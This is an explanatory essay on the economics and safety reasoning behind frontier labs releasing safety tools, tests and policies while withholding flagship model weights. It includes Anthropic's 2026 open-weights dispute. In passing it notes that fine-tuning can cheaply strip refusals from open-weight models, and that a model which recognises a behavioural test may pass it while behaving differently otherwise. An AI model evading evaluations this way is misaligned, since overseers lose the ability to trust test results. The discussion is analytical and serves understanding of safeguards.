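# Why frontier AI labs release safety methods but not the weights of their own models

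## What the labs release and what they keep

Frontier labs, the companies whose best AI models are among the most capable in the world, practice selective openness. They publish a good deal of their safety work, including test software, research methods and written policies, but generally do not release the weights of the models that earn their money.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows the contrast most plainly. In 2025 it gave away Petri, a program that puts a model through simulated situations and scores it for deception and other bad behaviour, and it later handed the program to a nonprofit. Anyone can run Petri on any company's model, but Anthropic does not let people download Claude. Masnick (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* at the end of July that Anthropic had so far refused to release any model for download, and it appears to have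 released none since.

### Weights, and what a customer gets instead

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The weights start out random, and training on an enormous amount of text adjusts them a little at a time until the model's predictions are good. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while outsiders can use a closed model only through a service that its developer or a partner runs.

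Good weights take data centres and months of work to produce, but anyone who has them can copy them onto a hard drive. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters (another word for weights), according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). At one byte per parameter, that is 816 gigabytes, and Meta advertises the model for use on desktop Apple computers. OpenAI's much smaller gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion parameters and needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which a consumer laptop can supply, according to Jackson's *OpenAI Launches GPT-OSS, Its First ‘Open’ AI Models Since 2019* (2025).

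Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without its developer and can fine-tune it, or train it further on new examples. Fine-tuning can adapt the model to a hospital's records or remove its refusal to help with a weapon. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that removing such refusals takes little money or effort, and that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident while fine-tuning for something harmless. Standard tests often miss the damage.

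Customers of a closed model pay for its answers but don't receive its weights. OpenAI charges $8 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship since November 2026, and $40 per million tokens it generates, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. A job that reads 100,000 tokens and writes 10,000 would therefore cost $1.20. Customers can change their instructions but not the model, and they pay again for each new job.

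A developer that keeps its weights also keeps powers that a release would end. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that developers who release weights can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports. Running the model on its own servers lets a company both cut off criminals and charge other users, which is a large part of why its motives are so hard to judge.

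### Degrees of access

Access to a model ranges from closed to open, and the hosted service just described is at the closed end. A fine-tuning service is slightly more open. The customer sends in examples, and the developer trains a private variant on them and keeps it on its own machines. The customer gets a model with different behaviour, but the developer can still inspect the examples and refuse the job.

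The next step is to release the weights, which nobody can reverse. A developer can also release the training data and code, which could in principle let others rebuild the model or trace a fault to its source. Ai2, an American nonprofit research institute, publishes its training data, data mixes and checkpoints (snapshots of the weights partway through training), but hardly any commercial developer goes that far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, asks for. Nearly everything that companies market as open-source AI is more accurately called "open-weight".

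A licence can in theory restrict some uses of open weights, but in practice this protection seems weak. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. They conclude that technical access to the weights matters more than legal restrictions on them.

The single scale is a simplification. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma divide an AI system into eight components, including computing hardware, data, source code, weights, operating records and the people involved, and argue that each has its own range from open to closed. They also warn that large technology companies can use openness to entrench their power. On their account, it is more useful to ask which components a lab opens, and how each choice affects safety, competitors and the lab itself, than to ask whether the lab is open.

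Some writers have looked for ways to get the benefits of openness without releasing a model's weights, which can't be undone. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) accepted that open release had mostly been good for software, but argued that some upcoming models might carry risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits, at least at first, and explored other ways to share them. When closed labs release safety methods, it can look like a similar compromise, though they aren't sharing the model itself.

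### Five kinds of safety method

A safety method here means any technique, tool, test, classifier or written policy meant to make AI models safer or to check whether they are safe. Labs release five kinds, which differ in what a rival needs to use them.

Published techniques are ways of training a model, usually described in a paper and sometimes released with code. Anthropic's best-known example is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against a list of written principles. To use it, a rival needs engineers, computing power and the weights of its own model, but not Anthropic's weights. A customer who only rents a model cannot apply the technique. A newer technique, from Anthropic and the firm AE Studio, trains a model so that knowledge of a subject such as advanced virology sits in a separate module, which the developer can remove before release. According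 to AE Studio's press release, one model trained this way matched several models trained separately from scratch, at every size tested. The most obvious users are developers who publish their models' weights, which Anthropic does not do.

Test software such as Petri requires much less. It sends messages to a model and scores the replies, so a rival needs only the code, permission to query the model, and money for the queries. It works on both closed and open models. But it observes only behaviour, so a model that behaves well because it has recognised the test may still score well.

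Safety classifiers are separate models, generally small ones, that label content as allowed or not under a policy. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are all available for download. To use a classifier, a rival needs its weights or a hosted version of it, and enough computing power to check each message. The rival doesn't need the weights of the model being guarded, because the classifier works on the text going into and coming out of that model. Classifiers protect a hosted model far better than a downloadable one, because someone who downloads an open-weight model to do harm can leave the classifier out.

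Interpretability tools require the most access, because users must have the weights of the model they are studying. The tools trace which internal patterns are active while a model produces an answer, and researchers use them to strengthen or suppress a pattern and see what changes. A rival lab can use the tools on its own model, but a university group has to find an open-weight one. Anthropic's published software for tracing a model's internal steps therefore depended on other companies' models, and first ran on small open ones from Google and Meta. Google, by contrast, fitted its Gemma Scope interpretability tools to its own open-weight Gemma models.

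The last kind is the written policy. The most important policies here are safety frameworks, in which a company says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model at that level, given suitable tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework requires stronger safeguards for such a model.

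Copying such a policy takes no weights and almost no money, but how hard it is to follow depends on how a company releases its models. If the safeguards include monitoring users or withdrawing access, only a closed developer can provide them. Such a rule may be sensible and still burden open-weight developers more than closed ones.

A competitor with its own model can therefore use all five kinds without the releasing lab's best weights. This matters for the economics as well as for safety, because a lab can release its methods without giving away its product. Without the weights, however, outsiders cannot confirm what a lab reports about the inside of its flagship model, though they can apply a published interpretability tool to a small open one.

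### Five developers compared

OpenAI, Google and Meta all release the weights of some models, but not of their best ones. The usual generalisation that frontier labs release safety methods and keep their weights is therefore too broad. The table shows the position in late 2026.

| Developer | Flagship model | Flagship's weights | Other open-weight models | Main safety methods released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
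| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | None known | Petri; Constitutional AI; circuit-tracing software; Responsible Scaling Policy (its safety framework) |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-safeguard; research on training from human feedback; Preparedness Framework |
| Google | Gemini 4 | Closed | Gemma family | ShieldGemma; Gemma Scope; Frontier Safety Framework |
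| Meta | Muse Wonder | Apparently closed | Muse Spark Open; Muse Glimmer; older Llama models | Llama Guard; a safety framework |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3 | Open | Earlier Kimi models | None widely known |

Meta's row is partly inferred, because it assumes that Muse Wonder's weights are not public. Meta launched Muse Wonder on 12 October 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*) and three days later presented Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open-weight model to date. That description would be strange if the weights of a stronger Muse Wonder were already public. Muse Glimmer, from August, is a much smaller model with 30 billion parameters (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*).

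OpenAI's two open models, the gpt-oss models, are older. They date from August 2025 and were the company's first open language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Jackson compared them to o4-mini and o3-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning models at the time. None of the nine releases OpenAI listed between July and early November 2026 is described as open-weight.

Unlike the American companies, Moonshot publishes its best model, Kimi K3. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Kimi K3 came close enough to the American frontier to rattle Silicon Valley. In the 1 September 2026 ranking that Mozilla reproduces, the top four models were closed and the next four were open.

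The lead that closed models have over open ones gives a rough idea of what a lab protects by keeping its weights. Mozilla cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by about four months. Epoch's earlier estimates were 5 to 22 months in 2024, depending on the task, and about three months in October 2025. The methods differ, so these figures do not show a clear trend, but the recent ones are all short. Four months of exclusivity is very valuable to a company selling access, and may also be very valuable to people patching security holes before attackers get the same tools. The size of the lag therefore does not favour either the commercial or the security explanation for keeping weights.

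### Why the split, and do the methods spread?

Two questions follow. Why do the labs divide their work in this way? And do the methods they give away spread to anyone else?

Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial reason to keep their weights, since they earn their revenue by selling access to models that only they hold. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that how a company makes money helps predict its stance on open weights. Nvidia, which sells chips, gains from every additional model, whoever makes it. Some critics, including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, go further and suspect regulatory capture, meaning safety rules that end up shielding the largest companies from competitors.

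Amodei gives the safety answer in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (July 2026). He argues that open-weights models may be riskier than closed ones because guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them. Anthropic would keep its flagship, Claude Fable, closed under either answer, so that choice is very little evidence of its motive.

In the same statement, Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". An old or small Claude would seem to qualify, and OpenAI, Google and Meta have all released open-weight models well below their best. The danger of misuse explains withholding a flagship model much better than it explains releasing no models. Revenue could be the reason for withholding weaker models, but a lab might also hold back an old model to avoid revealing how it trains new ones, which is both a commercial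 and a safety concern.

A lab's motive for releasing a safety test does not determine whether the test makes models safer. Other developers choose whether to use it, and Özcan and colleagues found uneven uptake in 2025. Mistral, the French developer, had published a framework for moderating inputs but no further capability testing, while Meta had released its most advanced open models of the time without a public assessment against its own framework. Download counts are weak evidence of uptake. Stronger evidence would be another developer running the test before a release, publishing the result, and changing or delaying the model because of it.

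## The economics of giving away one product and selling another

Companies were giving away expensive software long before large language models existed, and economists have several explanations that don't depend on generosity, though they don't rule it out. Most of these explanations come from work on ordinary software, so some fit AI safety methods better than others.

### Complements

The best-known popular account is Joel Spolsky's *Strategy Letter V* (2002), which explains why large companies were paying programmers to write free software. It starts with complements, which are products that people usually buy together with another product, as drivers buy petrol for their cars. When a complement gets cheaper, demand for the other product rises. Cheaper flights to Miami bring more visitors, so a Miami hotel owner would welcome free flights. Spolsky advised companies to "commoditize" their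 products' complements, which means pushing prices down to what they would be if many competitors sold indistinguishable versions.

The price that matters is the total cost to the user, including the time spent installing a product and retraining staff. A free safety test that takes two engineers a month to use still costs the user their salaries for that month. A lab that wants safety tools to be cheap therefore has a commercial reason to document and maintain them as well as post the code.

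IBM's personal computer shows how the strategy can work and misfire. IBM built the machine from off-the-shelf parts and published a manual on how they connected, so that other firms could make memory cards and disk drives for it. The add-ons became cheap and more people bought PCs. But the manual also made it easier for rivals to clone the whole computer. Microsoft had taken care not to sell IBM an exclusive licence to the operating system, so it could license MS-DOS to all of them. Competition drove down the price of PCs, and Microsoft sold more copies of MS-DOS. The PC had become a commodity that increased demand for Microsoft's product, as IBM had intended the add-ons to do for the PC.

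Spolsky argues that Sun Microsystems made a different mistake by promoting Java. Sun sold computers, so it made sense to support free software that ran on them. But Java let the same program run on any make of computer, which gave customers less reason to buy Sun's. A company that gives some things away has to keep something else scarce, and for a frontier lab the obvious candidate is the model.

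Spolsky also explains Netscape's decision to publish its web browser's code as a way to sell more server software, but he partly retracts this. He thinks it more likely that Netscape's programmers wanted to publish, that managers who didn't understand the technology went along, and that the plan happened to suit the company. Something similar could be true of AI labs. Their researchers often like to publish, and releasing safety methods could be profitable for a lab even if profit wasn't the reason for doing it.

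Some safety methods are complements of a model. A bank that wants a chatbot for its customers needs a model and a way to stop it revealing account details, and the less the bank spends on the safeguard, the more it can pay for the model. Classifiers and test software fit this description well, but interpretability tools don't, because customers of a closed model don't have the weights these tools require. A written policy is a complement only if it reassures the people who sign the contract.

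### A worked example

Suppose that 100 buyers value a safely deployed model at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $100. None of them will deploy the model without a safety tool, which each must buy from an outside supplier for $20. For simplicity, assume that running the model costs the lab nothing.

If the tool costs $20 and the lab charges p dollars for its own product, a buyer pays p + 20 in total, and 80 − p buyers will pay that. The lab earns p × (80 − p), which peaks at $1,600, with 40 buyers paying $40 each. If the tool is free, the lab earns p × (100 − p), which peaks at $2,500, with 50 buyers paying $50 each. Buyers are better off too, because their total bill falls from $60 to $50.

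If a rival offers an equally good model, the lab can't charge more than $25. The free tool then no longer lets the lab raise its price, but it still brings in more buyers.

| Market | Cost of the tool | Price of the model | Buyers | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab | $20 | $40 | 40 | $1,600 |
| One lab | Free | $50 | 50 | $2,500 |
| Two equal labs | $20 | $25 | 55 | $1,375 |
| Two equal labs | Free | $25 | 75 | $1,875 |

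Releasing free tooling is more worthwhile for a lab with a larger market share. If the tooling adds $500 to total sales, a lab with half the market gains $250, while a lab with a tenth gains only $50. If the tool cost $100 to write and maintain, the larger lab would release it and the smaller one would wait for somebody else to. In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2002) expected this kind of free-rider problem to limit corporate support for open-source projects, unless the companies that benefited formed a consortium.

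The argument has a gap, because the lab could include the tool in its own service and keep it from the rival. The rival's customers would still pay $25 for a model and $20 for a tool, so the lab could charge just under $45 and win all 55 buyers, earning nearly $2,475. If it published the tool, it would earn half of $1,875, or about $938. A lab with no rival doesn't need to publish either, since it could earn its $2,500 by bundling the tool with the model.

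Complements explain why a lab would want its customers to have a free tool, but not why it would let competitors have it. Publishing the tool makes commercial sense when keeping it secret would win few customers or give only a brief advantage, as when a rival could write an equivalent in a month. It also makes sense if customers use several companies' models and want one tool that works on all of them, or if outsiders will improve the code. It is harder to explain commercially why a lab would publish a safety tool that customers would pay for and rivals could not easily match.

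### Why laggards open what leaders sell

In *The Economics of Technology Sharing*, Lerner and Tirole (2004) explain that releasing something a company could sell generally makes economic sense only if the extra profit on a complementary product exceeds the profit the released product would have made. They compare the strategy to giving away a razor to sell blades, and their examples include Hewlett-Packard, which released code in the hope of selling related services.

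The condition is much easier for a laggard to meet. In the market with two equal labs and free tools, a leader with half of the sales earns about $938 and a third company with 5% earns about $94. Suppose that either company would lose all of its model sales by releasing its model's weights, but would earn $200 more from another business, such as cloud computing. The laggard would gain $106 and the leader would lose $738. As Lerner and Tirole observe, the runner-up's share can be tiny when customers find it costly to switch or want what everybody else uses, so it gives up very little revenue by releasing its product. A release also assures users that nobody can withdraw the product later.

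A released model also hurts the leading labs because it is a free substitute for what they sell. If it pushed the going price from $25 to $10, the number of buyers would rise from 75 to 90, but total sales would fall from $1,875 to $900. A lab that depends on model sales would not welcome this change, but a company that rents out the computers on which all 90 buyers run their models would. That company has a reason to commoditise models because they are a complement to its own product.

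*Mixed Source* (Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes, 2009) models these choices formally. A firm sells software made of a core program and extensions, which are worthless without a core. It can open either part or both. Users improve whatever it opens, but opening the core also creates a free competitor. When two such firms compete, the one with the lower-quality product is generally more inclined to open something. When the two products are close in quality, one firm tends to stay closed while the other opens part of its software.

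Their analysis of a company facing an outside open-source project is more relevant to safety tools. If the outside project already has a core program, the company becomes wary of open-sourcing its extensions, because anyone could combine the two into a stronger free product. If the core is a language model and the extensions are safety tools, a good open-weight model such as Kimi K3 should make closed labs more reluctant to publish tools that work on it. Concern for safety should make them more willing, since better safeguards seem most useful for capable models that nobody can recall. Safety tools are only roughly like software extensions, but this is one of the few cases where commercial interest and concern for safety would lead a lab to act differently.

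The theory also implies that a company's openness should change with its competitive position. A company that catches up with its rivals has more to lose from releasing its weights, which may explain Meta's move from open Llama models to a closed flagship.

### Reasons to help a competitor

A lab can benefit when its rivals use its safety methods, even if no customer does. One reason is that an accident at one lab can hurt all of them, by frightening customers or provoking a ban. For example, if a rival's accident would cost the lab $1,000, and a released tool would cut the chance of one from 5% to 3%, the lab's expected loss would fall from $50 to $30, so the release would be worth $20 to it.

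That is much less than the $250 from extra sales, but it grows with the size of the accident. If the accident would cost the lab $50,000, the same tool would be worth $1,000. The benefit also depends entirely on the rival using the tool. A lab with this motive should therefore care most about the most careless developer, even if that developer has hardly any customers, and should be willing to help with installation, while a lab selling complements has no reason to make that effort.

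Selfish fear of an accident that would hurt the whole industry can lead a lab to act nearly as it would out of concern for the public. The two motives lead to different conduct when harm would fall on outsiders without hurting the industry, such as a slow rise in fraud that nobody traces to a particular model. A lab protecting only its own business would spend little on preventing that.

#### Sharing the groundwork

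Companies also share work to get help with it. Joachim Henkel's *Selective revealing in open innovation processes* used 268 responses to study firms that adapt the Linux operating system for use inside devices. The firms contributed many of their own developments to the public code without being obliged to, and other firms gave them informal help in return. They had to balance this sharing against protecting their intellectual property, and selective openness is an attempt to do both.

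In a separate model of two competing firms, Henkel showed that voluntary sharing can be stable. Both firms need the same two complementary technologies, but a different one matters more to each firm. Under some conditions, both firms do better when they have to share than when they keep everything secret. This is probably because a firm loses least by sharing technology in areas where it isn't trying to beat its competitor.

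Safety methods could be groundwork of this kind if customers choose between models mainly on ability and price. Once customers start choosing on safety, the methods become part of the product and labs have less incentive to share them. Openness can also spread among firms. Henkel, Simone Schöberl and Oliver Alexy found in *The emergence of openness* (2014) that component makers first became more open because customers demanded it. Some firms then learned that openness helped their business and began to compete on it.

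#### Setting the standard

Shapiro and Varian, in *The Art of Standards Wars*, describe standards wars as "battles for market dominance between incompatible technologies", such as the one between Microsoft's and Netscape's browsers. Safety tests can also be incompatible, since two labs may measure deception differently and give the same model different scores. If regulators, insurers and large customers settle on one test, the lab that wrote it will already have organised its training and reporting around that test, while its competitors will have to adjust theirs.

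Giving a test away is a good way to make it the standard. Users want the test that others use because they can then compare results, so an early lead tends to grow. The lab benefits later, when it has a say in what the next version measures. A lab might also publish a test mainly to keep a competitor's from becoming the default. Spolsky suggests that Netscape kept supporting a free browser partly for a similar reason, to stop Microsoft from owning the only one.

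Other companies may hesitate to depend on a test that a competitor controls. Netscape's first proposed licence for its browser code aroused suspicion because it let the company use outsiders' improvements in its own closed products. Outside developers contributed only about two dozen postings in the first year. *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* attributes much of the trouble to tangled code rather than the licence, but Netscape did give up the right to use improvements in this way. Hewlett-Packard released code through an intermediary run by well-known open-source programmers, and IBM gave half a million lines of database code to the nonprofit Apache Software Foundation. Lerner and Tirole interpret such arrangements as a way for a company to show its commitment to keeping a project open.

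A lab may hand a safety test to a neutral body, giving up control so that the test is more widely adopted. A lab that wants to set the standard and one that sincerely wants reform would both have reason to do this, so the handover doesn't show which motive the lab has. Looking at who appoints the people who write the next version is more informative.

#### Raising rivals' costs

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, as long as the rule raises its competitors' costs by more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman named this strategy "raising rivals' costs" in 1983.

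In the market with free tools and a price of $25, a lab with half the sales earned about $938. Suppose a new safety rule costs this lab $5 per customer and its rival $15, because the lab already does most of what the rule requires. If the rival passes on its extra cost, the price rises to $40 and the number of buyers falls from 75 to 60. Half of them still buy from the lab, which makes $35 on each and earns $1,050. The lab gains about $112, while the remaining buyers each pay $15 more and 15 others stop buying.

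The example shows that supporting regulation isn't necessarily a sacrifice. It doesn't show whether the rule is a good one, since preventing a serious accident could easily be worth more than the buyers lose. Publishing a tool normally lowers competitors' costs, so releasing software is poor evidence that a lab is trying to raise them. Better evidence would be a lab that campaigns to make its own practices compulsory while keeping the cheap ways of complying to itself.

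#### Recruiting researchers

Many scientists want to publish, and some accept lower pay to do so. The economist Scott Stern compared job offers that the same biologists received from different employers, and found that employers who let staff take part in open science tended to offer lower wages. Letting scientists publish can therefore save a company money even if nobody uses the results.

Companies worry that competitors will hire away employees who become well known, but *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* notes that they also realise visibility attracts talented people and motivates existing staff. It also argues that open-source work suits tasks that impress other programmers, and tends to neglect easy interfaces and technical support. A lab that publishes to recruit is therefore likely to produce striking papers with named authors, and to be less interested in maintaining the code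 a year later. Safety researchers may care about the mission more than most scientists do, so a reputation for taking risks seriously could greatly help a recruiter, even one who doesn't share their concern.

### How open should a leader be?

The explanations so far treat release as a single decision. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, ask instead how open a leading developer should be when a competitor is on the way. The current version of their paper, from November 2026, models three companies over two periods:

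- The incumbent is the only developer selling a model in the first period. It chooses a high or a low fee for each unit of use, and decides how open to be.
- The deployer builds an application on the model, as the coding tool Cursor does, and decides how much work to put into adapting it. More work makes a better application, which people use more.
- The entrant arrives in the second period with another model at the low fee. The deployer then either stays with the incumbent or switches.

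Openness is a single number, η, covering everything that makes a model easier to adapt, from downloadable weights to documentation, tools and licence terms. In the first period, an application of quality Q costs the deployer cQ²/(1 + η) to build, where c is a constant, so more openness makes adaptation cheaper and increases use. But some of what the incumbent publishes also helps the deployer adapt the entrant's model later, so the cost of that adaptation falls by the same factor, 1 + η.

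Experience with the incumbent's model, by contrast, encourages a deployer to stay. Knowing the model's quirks divides the cost of staying by 1 + kQ, where k measures how much the deployer learns from use. At the terms both developers offer in the second period, the deployer stays if kQ is at least as large as η, meaning that its private knowledge of the incumbent's model saves it at least as much as the incumbent's published material would save it with the entrant's model.

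The incumbent then has three strategies worth considering. Under Harvest, it charges the high fee, opens up completely to encourage use, and accepts losing the deployer. Under Defend, it charges the high fee but restricts openness enough to prevent a switch. Under Dominate, it charges the low fee so that the deployer uses the model heavily and learns a lot. The incumbent can then be fairly open without losing the deployer.

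The table applies the paper's formulas to the values used in one of its illustrations. The deployer earns 5 per unit of use, the fee can be 2.5 or 0.5, c is 1, and openness can be at most 1.5.

| Learning (k) | Best strategy | First fee | Openness | Deployer's second model | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | Entrant's | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | Incumbent's | 7.9 |
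| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | Incumbent's | 9.0 |

Openness falls sharply and then rises again as learning gets stronger. So a very open developer may either have given up on keeping its customers or feel sure of keeping them, and one has to look at its prices to tell which.

Forcing the incumbent to open up completely can reduce the deployer's first-period effort. At k = 0.25 the incumbent could no longer keep the deployer, so it would switch to the high fee, and that effort would fall from about 5.1 to 3.1 despite the greater openness. Xu and colleagues call it an "openness trap" when this loss outweighs the benefit of easier switching later. With these numbers, that would require slightly stronger learning. Signatories of the July 2026 open-weights letter argued that open weights help customers avoid lock-in. In the model, openness does make switching easier, but the first seller may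 raise its price in response.

Xu and colleagues treat openness in general, leave the distinction between weights and tools to future work, and assume that the two models are about equally capable. Extending their analysis to safety tools is therefore an inference, but it would imply that a lab trying to keep its customers should prefer tools tailored to its own models. A test program that runs on anyone's model makes leaving easier, because a customer can repeat its safety checks on a competitor's model with little extra work. A closed leader's release of such a program doesn't fit Defend unless the program does little to help customers switch or brings the lab some other benefit.

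*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a "generalist" makes a base model, a "specialist" improves it for a particular use, and the two bargain over the revenue. If the generalist opens the model, it loses licence income but gains some reputation and shifts the cost of running the model to others. Without regulation, the generalist tends to close a strong model, which sells without a specialist's help, and to open a weak one, partly so that the specialist will improve it. The paper cites Google, which releases weaker open models alongside its closed ones, as an example.

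The game then adds a regulator that defines "open source" and penalizes models that fall short. If the base model is weak, a moderate rule can leave both companies better off. If it is strong, a rule can at most move income from the generalist to the specialist, and if the definition is too demanding, the generalist pays the penalty and keeps its model closed. The game leaves out safety risks and competition between generalists, so it cannot show whether a strong model ought to be open.

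Investors also seem to distinguish open from closed releases. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, looked at American bond yields around 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 of them open-weight. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, the yield on 30-year government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points for closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points for open ones. This gap was statistically clearer than the rise around open releases, which was indistinguishable from the general trend in some checks.

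Neither the model's performance nor its country of origin explained the difference. Björkegren suggests that investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely or lead more firms to borrow and invest, but acknowledges that release dates may have coincided with other news. Share prices would test more directly whether open models threaten the companies that sell closed ones, but those results were too noisy to settle the question. The study therefore provides little evidence about any lab's motives.

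### What each explanation predicts

A lab that is sincerely concerned about safety should act on that concern even when doing so costs it money. It should help competitors use its methods, publish results that embarrass it, and release tools for open-weight models even if those tools make the models more attractive to its own customers. It would also keep some methods secret, since publishing the details of a safeguard can help people get around it. Withholding its flagship model's weights doesn't help distinguish this motive from a commercial one, because both would lead to the same decision.

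A lab can have several of these motives at once, and its staff may disagree about them. The table's last column gives the evidence that would count most against each explanation.

| Explanation | What the lab should release | What it should keep | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | Well-documented tools that paying customers need | Model weights; tools that win customers from rivals | The tool is of little use to the lab's customers |
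| Laggard's strategy | Weights that would earn little, and tools that make them useful | Whatever earns its money | The company stays just as open after it catches up |
| Shared accidents | Tools against accidents that would hurt the whole industry | Methods that win customers | The lab makes no effort to get rivals to use them |
| Standard-setting | Tests and policies, early and in a form that is easy to adopt | Influence over later versions | The lab gives up all influence, or adopts a rival's standard |
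| Selective openness | Groundwork that outsiders can improve | Whatever makes customers choose the lab | The lab neither seeks nor uses outside contributions |
| Raising rivals' costs | Policies it already meets, with support for making them compulsory | Cheap ways to comply | The lab helps rivals to comply, or backs rules that burden it more |
| Recruitment | Striking research with named authors | Commercially valuable details | The lab pays for years of dull maintenance |
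| Sincere concern for safety | Whatever reduces risk most, including help for rivals and unflattering results | Dangerous weights; details that would help attackers | The lab withholds a useful method that carries no misuse risk, or drops a commitment once it becomes expensive |

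## Anthropic's closed weights: the open-weights letter and the share prospectus

Commercial and safety motives would both have led Anthropic to keep Claude's weights private, but two events in 2026 gave outsiders more evidence of its reasons. In July, an argument over Chinese models pushed Anthropic to publicly explain its view of open weights. In October, it applied to sell shares to the public, which legally required it to tell investors what could damage its business.

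### The July letter

The argument began with Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model. Axios reported that it came close to the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. American companies could download it and do much of what they did with Claude without paying Anthropic.

In response, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although Axios pointed out that the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models yet. The administration also accused Chinese developers of distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Bessent called this theft and threatened sanctions. Masnick, writing in Techdirt (2026), doubted the claim that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, because Fable 5 had not been out for long and had been offline for part of that time.

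On Friday 24 July, 25 organisations signed an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models, help researchers and start-ups get computing power, and fund shared datasets and tests. People soon noticed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not signed. OpenAI and Google did so over the weekend. More than 50 companies had backed the letter by the following Tuesday, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026). Anthropic still hadn't signed in August, when Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* counted over a hundred backers, including Amazon and Intel.

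### What the signatories sell

If complements explain the letter, most signatories should sell something that people need more of when models are free.

| Main business | First signatories |
|---|---|
| Chips and computers | Nvidia, Dell |
| Cloud computing and business IT | Microsoft, IBM |
| Software and online services | Box, CrowdStrike, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx |
| Developing open-weight models | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Meta, Mistral, Reflection |
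| Hosting or ranking other developers' models | Hugging Face, Arena |
| Investing in start-ups | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator |
| Nonprofits and advocacy groups | American Innovators Network, Linux Foundation, Mozilla |
| Mining | Mariana Minerals |

The explanation works well for the chip, computer and cloud companies. It also works for the software companies, although for them a model is more like an ingredient than a complement. These companies, together with Hugging Face and Arena, make up 13 of the 25. The developers of open-weight models were defending their own product. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation supported open software long before language models existed, so principle explains their signatures at least as well as business interest does.

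Anthropic has agreed to buy about $114.5 billion of computing from Google, $110 billion from Amazon and $44.9 billion from Microsoft, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese account of the prospectus. All three suppliers signed the open-weights letter. They earn money whether people run Claude or Kimi K3 on their machines.

OpenAI signed the letter even though it depends on selling access to closed models, much as Anthropic does, and had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models before the letter came out. But the letter doesn't commit anyone to releasing a model, and OpenAI already had two open-weight models to point to. Refusing to sign could also have made it look hostile to half the industry while it was preparing to sell shares.

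A company's business predicts its position fairly well, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI signed and Anthropic didn't. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* attributes some of the difference to temperament, since Anthropic is more willing to be openly confrontational even where the two companies nearly agree. Anthropic gave up goodwill by refusing to sign, even though signing would have had almost no downside, which suggests that it disagreed with the text. The refusal is weaker evidence that the disagreement was about safety, because a company that hoped for restrictions on its cheaper competitors would have refused too.

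### Amodei's reply

Anthropic published Amodei's answer on Monday 27 July. He denied ever calling for a ban on open weights and welcomed open models that lack dangerous capabilities. He then described two fears and ranked them.

His greater fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military domination or for repression at home. This fear applies whether or not those models have open weights. The most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army.

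Amodei's second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they act against their developers' intentions. Open weights do matter here, because they are hard to guard or monitor and impossible to withdraw. But he thinks that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would achieve nothing, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

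He asked for three policies instead. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling. It should crack down on industrial-scale distillation. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety tests before release. The tests would have to be global to be effective, and he thought China might cooperate on the risk of biological weapons out of self-interest.

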